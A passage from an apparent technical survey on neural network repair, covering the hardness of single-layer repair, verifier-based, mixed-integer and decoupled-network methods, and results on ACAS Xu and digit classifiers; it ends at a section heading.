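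Limiting how much the weights can change helps the solver for the same reason that a small input region helps a verifier: it settles the states of more units in advance. If no weight in the example may change by more than 0.25, the sum entering the first unit is at most −3.25 and the sum entering the second is at least 0.25. The first unit is therefore inactive and the second active, and the solver can show without a split that no repair exists within this limit. A larger limit makes a repair more likely to exist but leaves more states undecided.

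In the worst case, changing a single layer is still hard. Goel and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find hidden weights for which a sum of two or more ReLUs reproduces a finite list of outputs, even when such weights exist and all the output weights are 1. For a single ReLU, the task is a linear program because the required output determines the unit's state. A positive output means that the unit is on, and zero means that its weighted sum is at most zero. But when two ReLUs must add up to 3, one or both could be on. Sotoudeh and Thakur credit the NP-hardness of single-layer repair to Goldberger and colleagues, but Goldberger and colleagues convert repair into verification, which shows that single-layer repair is no harder than verification. The proof by Goel and colleagues is the one that shows it is NP-hard.

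### Why the output layer is easy

The output layer usually has no ReLU after it, so changing its weights cannot switch any unit. For the input (3, 4), the hidden units output 0 and 2 whatever happens in the output layer, and the scores are

y₁ = −2 + 2w₇ and y₂ = 2 + 2w₈.

The requirement y₁ ≥ y₂ becomes w₇ − w₈ ≥ 2, a single linear inequality. The smallest repair in the L-infinity norm is w₇ = 1 and w₈ = −1. Listing more inputs would add inequalities but no cases to split.

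The disadvantage is that the output layer can only recombine the hidden layers' outputs. The unknowns w₅ and w₆ drop out of the scores because they multiply a unit that is off, so changing them cannot repair this input. In the running example, only h₂ is on between 0 and 1, so changing the output weights can only rescale the line N(x) = −x there, and the output at 1 will always be twice the output at 0.5. No choice of output weights can meet a specification that requires −0.9 at 0.5 and −1 at 1, although changing the hidden layer's weights and biases could.

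### Some weights for all inputs

A polytope specification adds a further difficulty because the task becomes "there exist weights such that, for all inputs in the region, the output is acceptable". Even one free weight now multiplies an unknown, as in h₃ = ReLU(wx − 1), where both w and x are variables.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) describes repair over an input region as an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints, one for each input. Even checking a proposed set of weights is a full verification problem. A common approach is to repair a finite list of inputs, run a verifier, add any counterexample to the list and repeat. Each round is a point repair, but the rounds might never end. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop terminates for linear models and for a single ReLU unit if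 the verifier always returns the worst violation. They also showed that it can run forever on ReLU networks when the input region is unbounded. They could not determine whether it always terminates for bounded regions, which include the ACAS Xu properties. In their experiments on ACAS Xu and handwritten-digit networks, accepting the first counterexample found caused no visible problems and was usually faster than searching for the worst one.

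The difficulty of the whole problem depends on which weights the solver may use. Wurm considers repairs that change at most a given number of weights and proves two upper bounds on the difficulty.

| Permitted weights | Proved | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| A finite grid of values | repair lies in Σ₂ᴾ | repair is complete for Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any real values within linear limits | repair lies in ∃∀ℝ | repair is complete for ∃∀ℝ |

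Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP. A problem in this class is to decide whether some choice withstands every possible challenge, where choices and challenges are short strings of symbols. When values are restricted to a grid, the choice is the new weights and each challenge is an attempt to find a violation. Problems in ∃∀ℝ have the same form but use real numbers and polynomial constraints, which are needed here because the repair problem contains products of variables.

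The proofs place repair inside these classes, so it is no harder than their hardest problems, but they do not show that it is as hard, which completeness would require. Cohen and Stricman had already stated in 2022 that the problem is complete for the second level, but gave no proof. Repair is at least as hard as verification, because repair with zero permitted changes is verification. Wurm also warns that the two rows of the table are different problems. A tool that searches over real-valued weights and rounds them afterwards has solved the second problem, and the rounded weights may violate the specification.

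Cohen and Stricman gave Z3 the full "exist … for all" formula, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt. Their smaller network had two inputs, four hidden ReLUs and 22 weights and biases, and the specification required one class throughout a small region around a chosen point. When Z3 could change only one parameter, it found a repair for nine of the 22 parameters and proved that the other 13 had none, taking five seconds on average. When it could change two, 156 of the 231 pairs gave a repair, 61 were impossible and 14 ran out of time, and the average rose to about 40 seconds. Across all their settings, the best repair had an accuracy of 86.9% with one parameter and 99.3% with two, compared with 99.5% before the repair. A simple loop of retraining and verification reached 97.3% on the same task in a few tens of seconds at most.

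## Minimal single-layer repair by exact search

A verifier can search for an unknown input, so Goldberger and colleagues treat the unknown weights as inputs. They take an input that the network gets wrong, allow the weights of one layer to change, and build a second network whose inputs are those changes. An ordinary verifier can then find a repair or prove that none exists within a given limit.

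### Turning weight changes into inputs

The layers before the repaired one keep their weights, so for a given faulty input they always pass on the same numbers. Take again the network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which puts the input (3, 4) in class 2 instead of class 1. If only the hidden layer may change, its units receive

u₁ = 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 and u₂ = 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2.

This is an ordinary layer with four inputs, w₁ to w₄. Its weights, 3 and 4, come from the faulty input, and its biases, −5 and 2, are the sums that the units received before the repair. The ReLUs and the output layer follow as before. The query is satisfiable if some values of w₁ to w₄, all between −δ and δ, give y₁ ≥ y₂ + m. In verification a solution is usually a counterexample, but here it is the repair. If the query is unsatisfiable, no change of size δ or less to this layer can correct the output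 for this input.

For a list of faulty inputs, the method makes one copy of the new network per input and connects all the copies to the same weight changes. The verifier treats them as one large network. Even a single copy can have many unknowns. An ordinary query about an ACAS Xu aircraft network has five unknown inputs, while changing the weights between two of its 50-unit hidden layers introduces 2,500 unknown weight changes.

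Each query only determines whether a repair of size δ exists, so Goldberger and colleagues use binary search to find the smallest δ, halving the interval that contains it until the interval is narrow enough.

### The four cases of the example

The two scores are y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ + h₂, so class 1 wins by at least m exactly when h₁ − h₂ ≥ m/2. With two ReLUs there are four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | What must hold | Smallest δ |
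|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 ≥ m/2 | impossible |
| off | on | −u₂ ≥ m/2 | impossible |
| on | off | u₁ ≥ m/2 and u₂ ≤ 0 | 5/7 + m/14 |
| on | on | u₁ − u₂ ≥ m/2 and u₂ ≥ 0 | 5/7 + m/14 |

In the third case, u₁ has to rise from −5 to m/2. Changes of at most δ can raise it by at most 3δ + 4δ = 7δ, so 7δ must be at least 5 + m/2. Turning the second unit off requires a δ of only 2/7. In the fourth case, u₂ is at least zero, so u₁ must again reach m/2 or more, and the lower bound on δ is the same. One minimal repair sets w₁ and w₃ to 5/7 + m/14 and w₂ and w₄ to −2/7, which puts the second unit on the border between on and off.

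The condition u₂ ≥ 0 in the last row is easy to overlook, but without it the solver could raise u₁ and lower u₂ at the same time and wrongly accept δ = 1/2 + m/28. For a small margin, those changes make both sums about −1.5, so both units are off and the scores tie at zero.

The query needs a margin to rule out ties. Goldberger and colleagues' example uses the query y₁ ≥ y₂, which has no margin, so a tie satisfies it. Setting w₂ = w₄ = −2/7 turns both units off and produces a tie, so a change of 2/7 is enough even though class 1 doesn't win. With any positive margin, the minimal change is more than 5/7.

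For m = 0.1 the smallest change is about 0.7214. A binary search that starts with δ = 1 gets these answers:

| δ | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | satisfiable |
| 0.5 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.75 | satisfiable |
| 0.625 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.6875 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.71875 | unsatisfiable |
| 0.734375 | satisfiable |

After seven queries, the search has narrowed the answer to an interval about 0.016 wide.

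### The output layer and the L1 norm

If only the output layer may change, the problem is a linear program. Its optimum is 1 without a margin and 1 + m/4 with a margin m. Changing the hidden layer therefore allows a smaller repair in this example, but finding that repair requires a search over cases.

Goldberger and colleagues use a linear program only for the L-infinity norm. They write that the absolute values in the L1 norm prevent a linear encoding, and they minimise that norm with a verifier that supports absolute values. Their claim is mistaken, because auxiliary variables remove the absolute values. In the example, the linear program minimises t₇ + t₈ subject to w₇ − w₈ ≥ 2, −t₇ ≤ w₇ ≤ t₇ and −t₈ ≤ w₈ ≤ t₈. The optimum is 2, and changing w₇ alone achieves it. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear programs can minimise either norm.

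### What the smallest change does to accuracy

Goldberger and colleagues first tested their method on watermarks. A watermark is a secret input that a vendor has trained a network to label in an unexpected way. If a copy of the network still gives that label, the vendor can show where the copy came from. Removing a watermark is the same computation as a repair, since both change the label of a listed input. The smallest change to the network that removes the watermark measures how much tampering the watermark can survive.

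The test network classified handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 ReLUs, ten outputs and 100 watermarks. The repair could change only the 1,500 weights of the output layer. A watermark counted as removed if it received any of the other nine labels, so nine linear programs, one for each alternative label, are enough for one watermark. In every case, the smallest change moved the watermark to the label that had scored second highest.

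The network's accuracy on ordinary digits was 97% before the changes. Afterwards it depended heavily on the norm.

| Watermarks removed together | L-infinity: average accuracy (range) | L1: average accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (86–88%) | 94% (56–97%) |
| 2 | 79% (76–88%) | 90% (56–97%) |
| 3 | 71% (66–88%) | 86% (53–97%) |
| 5 | 59% (47–80%) | 86% (51–97%) |
| 25 | 9% (0.3–41%) | not tried |
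| 100 | 5% | not tried |

Changing the label of a single input while minimizing the L-infinity norm of the weight changes lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points every time. The largest weight change was only 0.34 on average, but in the case Goldberger and colleagues plotted, nearly all the weights changed. For the same watermark, the L1 solution changed one weight by about 35. Such a change can be harmless if few digits activate the hidden unit behind that weight, and very harmful if many do, which may be why the L1 results vary so much. Removing 100 watermarks made the network less accurate than random guessing, even though the repair used the smallest possible maximum weight change.

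The L1 runs stopped at five watermarks because the verifier became too slow. A linear program with auxiliary variables would probably have handled more. In one of these runs, removing five watermarks also removed 75 others without a significant loss of accuracy. A vendor would see this as a weakness, but it would help in a repair, because correcting a few inputs would also correct related ones.

### Repairing, verifying and repairing again

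To repair a whole input region, Goldberger and colleagues use the loop that adds each counterexample from the verifier to the list of inputs to correct. Each new repair starts from the original network and must correct every input on the list.

If this loop stops, the repair is minimal for the whole region. Any network that satisfies the property everywhere must also be correct on the listed inputs, so it cannot be closer to the original than the smallest repair for the list. Boetius and colleagues prove this and credit Goldberger and colleagues with the first version of the loop.

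Alternating between repair and verification may not terminate, even for a very simple model. Boetius and colleagues look for the θ closest to zero that keeps θ − x non-negative for every x from 0 to 1, which is θ = 1. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexamples x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to correct the latest counterexample, so θ also approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. A verifier that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would lead to the correct θ in one round.

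Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on an ACAS Xu network that sometimes advised a strong turn in situations where it should have advised a weak turn or none. They changed only the output layer and minimised the L1 norm of the weight changes. The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. They stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third repair. The repaired network no longer had some of the original violations, but it is not known whether others remained. The counterexamples lay far apart, which suggests that the fault was not confined to one small area.

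Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) later ran the method on 35 ACAS Xu repair problems, and it exceeded the three-hour time limit on all of them. Their own tool, *SpecRepair*, replaces the exact repair step with further training, in which every remaining counterexample adds a penalty to the loss. It looks for counterexamples with a fast optimiser and usually calls the verifier only once, at the end. SpecRepair fixed 28 of 36 problems, with a median accuracy of 99.5% relative to the original network. A rival tool, nRepair, which sends inputs that violate the specification to a modified copy of the network, fixed 29 with a median accuracy of 87.6%.

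These success rates are little evidence of how well the methods repair more serious faults, because all but three of the 36 problems concerned property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues reported as acceptable. On property 8, which had revealed a real fault, SpecRepair ran out of time and the verifier could not confirm nRepair's result. SpecRepair also drops the exact repair step, so it does not prove that its change is the smallest possible.

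### Mixed-integer repair

An optimiser can also handle the on/off choices directly. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables may only take whole values, here 0 or 1. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, introduce one such variable for each affected ReLU and each listed input. If a unit's sum u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the following constraints describe its output h:

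h ≥ u, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u − L(1 − φ), h ≤ Uφ.

These constraints force h = u when φ = 1 and h = 0 when φ = 0. If no weight in the example may change by more than 1, then u₁ lies between −12 and 2, and the last two constraints become h₁ ≤ u₁ + 12(1 − φ) and h₁ ≤ 2φ. Everything is now linear except the requirement that φ be 0 or 1. The solver first lets φ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier and gives a bound on the best solution. It then splits into cases where necessary. Tight values of L and U make the bound more useful.

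Majd and colleagues also change the objective, because a small weight change can still do damage. They give an example with two inputs and two hidden units. The numbers do not work as printed, but they do if one transposes the matrix of output weights and replaces the second test input, (100, 20), with (100, 2):

h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2), h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)

y₁ = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2, y₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 1.

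The input (9, 0) has the scores 0.8 and 1, so the network picks class 2 when class 1 is correct. Raising the weight 0.01 to 0.02 changes the scores to 0.94 and 0.93 and corrects the mistake. But the same weight multiplies 100 in the input (100, 2), whose scores change from 16.68 and 18.31 to 18.68 and 17.31. The network had correctly put this input in class 2 and now puts it in class 1.

Their program therefore minimises the sum of the squared error on a sample of training data and the largest weight change. The squared error makes this a mixed-integer quadratic program, or an ordinary quadratic program if only the output layer changes. "Minimal" then means the best fit to the sample with a penalty on large changes. This is closer to what an engineer wants, but it requires data that represents the network's normal use.

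In a small network trained to rotate points by 45 degrees, the best repairs changed weights by at most 0.39 when made in the first layer, 0.44 in the second and 0.76 in the output layer. Majd and colleagues also found violations in the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉ and corrected two groups of them separately, changing the output layer by at most about 0.0001 and 0.001. For these inputs, the network is allowed to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". To avoid an either-or constraint, they required both advisories to score better than the other three. The repair is not guaranteed to hold for inputs between the listed points.

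Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied the approach to a network that sets the ankle angle of a lower-leg prosthesis. The network had three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and the repair used 150 inputs. Changing the weights into the last hidden layer therefore requires up to 4,800 0/1 variables, one for each ReLU in that layer on each input. One requirement was that when the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 degree or at least 3. A linear program cannot express this either/or condition, but a mixed-integer program can use another 0/1 variable to select which bound applies.

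For this requirement, changing the output layer alone gave no solution. Changing a hidden layer corrected 93% of the violating samples in the tests, compared with 72% for fine-tuning and 76% for retraining. It took 480 seconds on average, compared with 18 for fine-tuning and 180 for retraining. Repairs of larger layers, with up to 256 units, took from several minutes to ten hours. As in the earlier work, the guarantee covers only the inputs given to the solver. The supplement proposes a loop with a verifier to extend the guarantee to a region.

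The reduction by Goldberger and colleagues works for any single layer, but they tested it only on the output layer. The 2023 paper describes the method itself as limited to the output layer.

### Activation patterns as targets

In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) give the hidden layer its own target so that they don't have to follow a change through all the later ReLUs. They record which of the layer's units are on and off for correctly classified inputs, and use decision trees to learn a typical pattern for each class. The repair then only has to make the misclassified inputs match the pattern for their correct class.

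In their example, all the correctly classified inputs of class 0 turn the first unit of the second hidden layer off and the second one on. For the faulty input (1.5, 2) both units are on, and the two scores tie at 12.69, which the network resolves in favour of class 1. The first hidden layer passes on 2.5 and 2.75, and the unit that should be off receives

2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75,

where δ is the change to one weight. This sum is at most zero if δ is −0.32 or lower. The solver returns −0.4, so the weight goes from −1.5 to −1.9, and the scores become 14 for class 0 and 10.5 for class 1. The solution is small but not minimal.

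The full tool first picks suspicious units and the incoming weights that carry more of the signal on faulty inputs than on correct ones. It runs the network on each example with ordinary numbers while keeping the weight changes as symbols, which produces constraints like the one above. The SMT solver Z3 then solves these constraints one class at a time. The result is a set of "experts", each a version of the network repaired for one class. The tool combines them by voting, by confidence or by merging their weight changes.

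Both shortcuts weaken the guarantee. A learned pattern makes the correct label likely but does not prove it. Output-layer repairs constrain the labels directly, but only within each expert, and the combined classifier may not satisfy the same constraints. The number of constraints also has to stay small. For the output layer, Usman and colleagues used five faulty and five correct inputs per class and let five weights change, because larger numbers often left no solution. Z3 solved the constraints in less than a minute per expert, while generating them took 15 to 60 minutes.

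NNrepair helped most with a digit classifier that an attacker had trained to classify any image with a white square in the corner as a 7. Repairing its output layer raised accuracy on such images from 10.4% to 55.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.6% to 95.5%. For classifiers with no planted fault, the best gain in overall accuracy was 0.2 percentage points.

### Changing more than one layer

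Allowing changes in several layers could make a repair smaller, but it reintroduces products of unknown weights. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid these products by splitting the network in two at a hidden layer. Their tool, 3M-DNN, chooses new values for that layer. It then repairs a single layer in each part with the method of Goldberger and colleagues, so that the first part produces these values from the faulty input and the second part turns them into the correct output.

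They illustrate this with a five-layer network that gives its only listed input the scores 11 and −11. The second score should exceed the first by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair in the L1 norm changes one output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of size 2.21. That weight multiplies 10, so the first score falls to −11.1.

The value 10 comes from a unit, two layers before the output, whose value is only 0.01. 3M-DNN cuts the network at this unit's layer and requires its value to be 0 instead, which takes a weight change of 0.01 in the first part. The scores are then 1 and −1, and changing one output weight by 2.1 raises the second score to 1.1. The total change is 2.11. Refaeli and Katz note that this is the smallest change for the chosen cut and values, but not necessarily overall.

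Choosing the values is the hard part because there are infinitely many. 3M-DNN tries points on a grid and returns the smallest repair it finds before time runs out. This repair always corrects the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist. Refaeli and Katz compared random choices, a greedy search that always moves to the neighbouring point needing the smallest change, and a tree search that also explores less promising directions. On 100 single-input repairs of a digit classifier, the average largest weight change was 0.152 with random choices, 0.0133 with the greedy search and 0.0139 with the tree search.

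Repairing two layers was only slightly better than repairing one. In 2,000 repairs of one input each, the greedy two-layer search needed an average change of 0.0305, compared with 0.0307 when only the output layer could change. Average accuracy after repair was 93.97% with two layers and 93.94% with one. With two inputs to correct, the changes were 0.0459 and 0.0464, respectively. The greedy search starts by leaving the middle layer's values unchanged, which amounts to repairing only the output layer, so it improved little on its starting point. It had up to 1,000 seconds per repair, whereas the single-layer method usually finished within a minute.

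Refaeli and Katz also tried one repair across three layers, with a one-hour limit on the search. Its largest weight change was 0.25, more than in any of the 2,000 single-layer repairs. Allowing changes in more layers cannot increase the smallest change needed, so the search probably ended well above that minimum.

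## Separating activations from values

Exact searches are slow because changing a weight can switch ReLUs on or off, so the solver must split the problem into cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this splitting by giving the network a second copy of its weights. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second computes the output. The repair changes only the second copy, so the same units stay on for any given input, and the output is an affine function of the weights in any one layer of that copy.

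### Gated linear units

The output of a ReLU unit is the product of an on/off gate and a weighted sum:

ReLU(w·x) = [w·x ≥ 0] × (w·x),

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w appear in both factors, which is the source of coupling. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, gave the gate its own weights g. They called the result a gated linear unit, or GaLU:

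[g·x ≥ 0] × (w·x).

If g equals w, this is an ordinary ReLU unit.

Fiat and colleagues wanted a simplified model for studying how networks learn, not a way to repair them. Gradient descent cannot train g, because the output has zero slope with respect to it, so they chose g at random and kept it fixed. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, every gate is then a known 0 or 1 for each training example, and fitting the remaining weights is ordinary linear regression. They proved that such a network can memorise m random examples, each with d inputs, using about m/d units, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best comparable result they knew of for ReLU networks required about m²/d units.

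The analysis of GaLU networks covers only one hidden layer. Adding a second layer couples activations to values again, because the second layer's gates depend on the first layer's output. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs w when the input is 1, and a second-layer unit is on when it receives at least 0.5. Lowering w from 1 to 0.4 turns the second unit off, even though w is not a gate weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore describe GaLU networks as decoupled networks that recouple after every layer.

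### Masking networks and Max-SMT

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces a "masking network", loosely inspired by GaLU, that keeps the gates separate at every depth. Each unit handles two numbers, an activation and a value, and each layer has separate weights for the two. A masked ReLU passes both numbers on unchanged if the activation is positive and replaces both with zero otherwise. Activations depend only on earlier activations, so changing the value weights cannot switch a unit on or off in any layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same design in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, where they call it a "frozen network".

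They used these networks to correct an ACAS Xu aircraft network. Their specifications listed regions where the advisory should change and where it should stay the same, and they reduced these regions to a finite list of points, often more than 30,000. If only one layer of value weights changes, each requirement at each point is linear in the weight changes, so a linear program could already have determined whether some change met every requirement.

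Sotoudeh and Thakur, however, wanted to meet as many requirements as possible, even if not all of them. This is a Max-SMT problem, in which the goal is to find values that satisfy the largest number of constraints when some may contradict one another. The number of ways to choose which constraints to give up grows exponentially, even if every constraint is linear. They tried the SMT solver Z3 on changes to several weights in a layer and found it very slow.

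The solution was to change one weight at a time. Each constraint then holds for an interval of changes to that weight, and the best change lies in the most intervals. Sorting the interval endpoints and sweeping through them finds this change in O(n log n) time for n constraints. The algorithm does this for every weight, makes the best change overall, and repeats.

This can miss a solution that needs two weights to change together. In the running example, N(x) = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃, the requirements are −1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0, and only the value weights into the hidden units may change.

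| Weight changed | Changes that correct x = 0.5 | Changes that correct x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x to h₂ | 0.6 to 1 | −0.67 to −0.53 |
| x to h₃ | none | 0.53 to 0.67 |

No single change corrects both inputs. The smallest change that corrects either one is about 0.53, and it corrects the input 1.5. Correcting the input 0.5 afterwards requires a larger weight into h₂, which makes the output at 1.5 wrong again. The algorithm therefore stops with one input corrected, although changing both weights together can correct both.

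On the aircraft network, changing five of about 13,000 weights was enough to meet most of the requirements. Each test used a two-dimensional slice of the input space, in which only the position of the other aircraft varied. Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked a second slice that the algorithm had not used, in which both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster.

| Fault to remove | Requirements met on the repaired slice | Requirements met on the faster slice | Seconds per weight change |
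|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets of strong turns among weak turns | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 23.6 |
| Band of weak left turns towards an aircraft behind | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 15.9 |
| Uneven border between strong left and strong right | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% | 4.7 |

The starting percentages are high partly because the specifications include behaviour that was already correct. None of the three patches met every requirement, so none was a provable repair of its whole specification. The third patch also made the network advise strong right in a small region of the faster slice where it had previously advised weak left.

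### The decoupled network

In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur dropped the maximisation and required every constraint to hold, which allowed them to use a linear program and change all the weights of a layer at once. They also extended the design beyond ReLU. The resulting decoupled network has an activation channel with weights Wᵢ and biases Bᵢ, and a value channel of the same shape with weights Wᵢ′ and biases Bᵢ′. Both channels start from the same input, so H₀ = V₀ = x. The activation channel is an ordinary network with activation function σ:

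uᵢ = WᵢHᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ, Hᵢ = σ(uᵢ).

The value channel computes its own sums, but replaces σ with a straight line:

sᵢ = Wᵢ′Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ′, Vᵢ = σ(uᵢ) + k(uᵢ)(sᵢ − uᵢ).

Here k(u) is the slope of σ at u, and the formula applies to each unit separately. The line is the tangent to σ at the sum in the activation channel, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call the linearisation of σ around that sum. The network's output is Vₙ, from the value channel. If the output layer has no activation function, Vₙ = sₙ.

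For ReLU, the tangent has only two forms. If u is positive, σ(u) = u and the slope is 1, so the value unit outputs u + (s − u) = s. If u is negative, σ(u) and the slope are both zero, so the value unit outputs 0 whatever s is. These two cases give the masked ReLU again. Unlike an ordinary ReLU, a value unit that is on can output a negative number. At u = 0 the ReLU has no single slope, and Sotoudeh and Thakur treat the unit as off.

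The function tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1, has a different tangent at every point. At u = −1 its value is about −0.76 and its slope about 0.42, so the value unit outputs

−0.76 + 0.42(s + 1) = 0.42s − 0.34.

The straight line equals tanh(−1) at s = −1, but at s = 4 it gives 1.34, although tanh never exceeds 1. The value channel therefore no longer computes tanh once the value weights change. Calculations with the line involve no approximation error, because the line is part of the new network's definition.

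In the decoupled copy of the running example, one can raise the weight from x to h₃ from 1 to 2 in the value channel only. To evaluate the resulting network at x = 0.75, one first runs the activation channel and records which units are on, then runs the value channel with those states.

| Step | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in the activation channel | −0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Recorded state | off | on | off |
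| Sum in the value channel | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Value passed on | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The output is −0.75. In the value channel, h₃ receives a positive sum but still passes on zero, because its counterpart in the activation channel is off. An ordinary network with the same weight of 2 would turn h₃ on and output −0.25.

### Three properties of decoupled networks

**An ordinary network equals its decoupled copy.** Both channels start with the original weights and the same input, so their first-layer sums are equal, s₁ = u₁. The term k(u₁)(s₁ − u₁) is then zero, so V₁ = σ(u₁) = H₁. The second layer therefore receives the same sums in both channels, and the argument repeats up to the output. This holds for any activation function, because a tangent always touches the curve at the point where it is drawn. Decoupling a network leaves its behaviour unchanged until someone changes a value weight.

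**For a fixed input, the output is affine in the weights of any one value layer.** Suppose that only value layer j changes. The activation channel takes no input from the value channel, so its sums and the tangents stay the same. The values that reach layer j also stay the same, because they come from earlier layers. Layer j multiplies these known values by the unknown weights and adds the biases, which is affine in the unknowns. The later layers apply only fixed weights and fixed tangents, and a composition of affine functions is affine.

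In the running example, let w be the value weight from x to h₃. At x = 1.5, h₂ and h₃ are on, so the output is −1.5 + (1.5w − 1) = 1.5w − 2.5 for every w. At x = 0.75, h₃ is off, so the output does not depend on w.

| Weight w | Ordinary, x = 0.75 | Decoupled, x = 0.75 | Ordinary, x = 1.5 | Decoupled, x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2/3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
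| 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| 4/3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike the ordinary network, the decoupled network has no kinks, so its slope at the original weight correctly predicts the effect of a change of any size.

**Changing value weights leaves the linear regions in place.** All inputs in a linear region of the original network share an activation pattern. The value channel therefore uses the same on/off states throughout the region, so the output is affine there for any value weights. In the example, the borders stay at 0 and 1 for every w. However, the output may now jump at a border, as it does by w − 1 at x = 1. This doesn't happen in an ordinary network because, as *Improving the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks through Integral Activation Transform* (2023) points out, a ReLU switches only when its sum is zero.

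This third property requires a piecewise-linear activation function such as ReLU. In a decoupled tanh network, the tangents change with the input, so the output is generally not affine in the input over any region. For each input, the output is still affine in the weights of a single value layer, which is enough for a point specification.

### Why only one value layer may change

Changing two value layers brings back the products of unknown weights. In the running example, change the value weight from x to h₂ to 1 + p and the output weight of h₂ to −1 + q. At x = 0.5 only h₂ is on, so the output is

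(−1 + q) × 0.5(1 + p) = −0.5 − 0.5p + 0.5q + 0.5pq.

The last term is a product of two unknowns. As in an ordinary network, such products can make the set of repairs non-convex, so a linear program no longer applies.

*Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) describes the output of a similar two-channel network as a sum over paths. A path runs from an input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. It contributes only if all its units are on, and its contribution is the input multiplied by every weight along the way. Because a path uses one weight from each layer, each contribution contains a single unknown if only one layer changes and a product of two unknowns if two layers change. But a bias in a later layer never multiplies the weights of earlier layers, so a linear program could change it together with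 those weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest two ways to repair several layers. One is a quadratically constrained program, which allows products of two unknowns but is much harder to solve in general. The other is to solve a linear program for one layer and then for another. Each step is easy, but the result may not be the smallest change across both layers.

### What the linear program does not solve

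Changing one layer of an ordinary ReLU network to meet a point specification is still NP-hard, as Tao and colleagues also note. Sotoudeh and Thakur obtain a polynomial-time method by repairing a decoupled network instead. Either kind of network may have a repair when the other has none.

The network of Goldberger and colleagues, which puts the input (3, 4) in class 2 instead of class 1, shows how a decoupled repair can be smaller. On this input the first hidden unit is off and the second is on. With these states fixed, the scores are y₁ = −s₂ and y₂ = s₂, where

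s₂ = 3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2.

Class 1 wins by a margin of 0.1 if s₂ is at most −0.05. This requires w₂ and w₄ to fall by about 0.293 each, whereas the smallest hidden-layer repair of the ordinary network needs a change of about 0.721. The decoupled repair works because the second unit, which is on, can output −0.05. In the ordinary network, the same weights would turn that unit off and leave both scores at zero.

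Tao and colleagues give a case in which the decoupled network has no repair but the ordinary one does. Their network computes

N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x) − 0.5,

which is constant at 0.5 for every x above 2. The specification asks for at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in the same linear region. However the value weights change, the decoupled network is affine on that region, so its output at 3 is the average of its outputs at 2.5 and 3.5. That average is at most 0.45, which is too low.

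An ordinary repair can move the border of the region. Changing just two hidden-layer biases, so that ReLU(x − 2) becomes ReLU(x − 3) and ReLU(0.5x) becomes ReLU(0.5x − 0.5), gives outputs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which meet the specification. So if the linear program has no solution, no change to the chosen value layer will work, but the ordinary network may still have a single-layer repair.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the value channel of an image classifier while keeping the gates fixed, which gives some idea of how much fixed gates restrict a network. With gates from a trained network, the classifier reached 79.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, compared with 80.32% for the ordinary network. With gates from a random network, it reached only 67.09%. A network can therefore be nearly as accurate with fixed gates if they come from a trained network.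 But this experiment trained every value layer, while a repair may change only one and has to satisfy every listed requirement.

The decoupled network also takes more memory and computation. A simple implementation stores and evaluates two full networks, but Tao and colleagues note that storing the original weights and the one repaired layer is enough. The two channels give identical results up to the repaired layer, so a program only needs to compute them separately from there on. If the repaired layer is the output layer, the engineer does not need a second channel and can put the new weights straight into the ordinary network.

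## Computing a single-layer repair by linear programming

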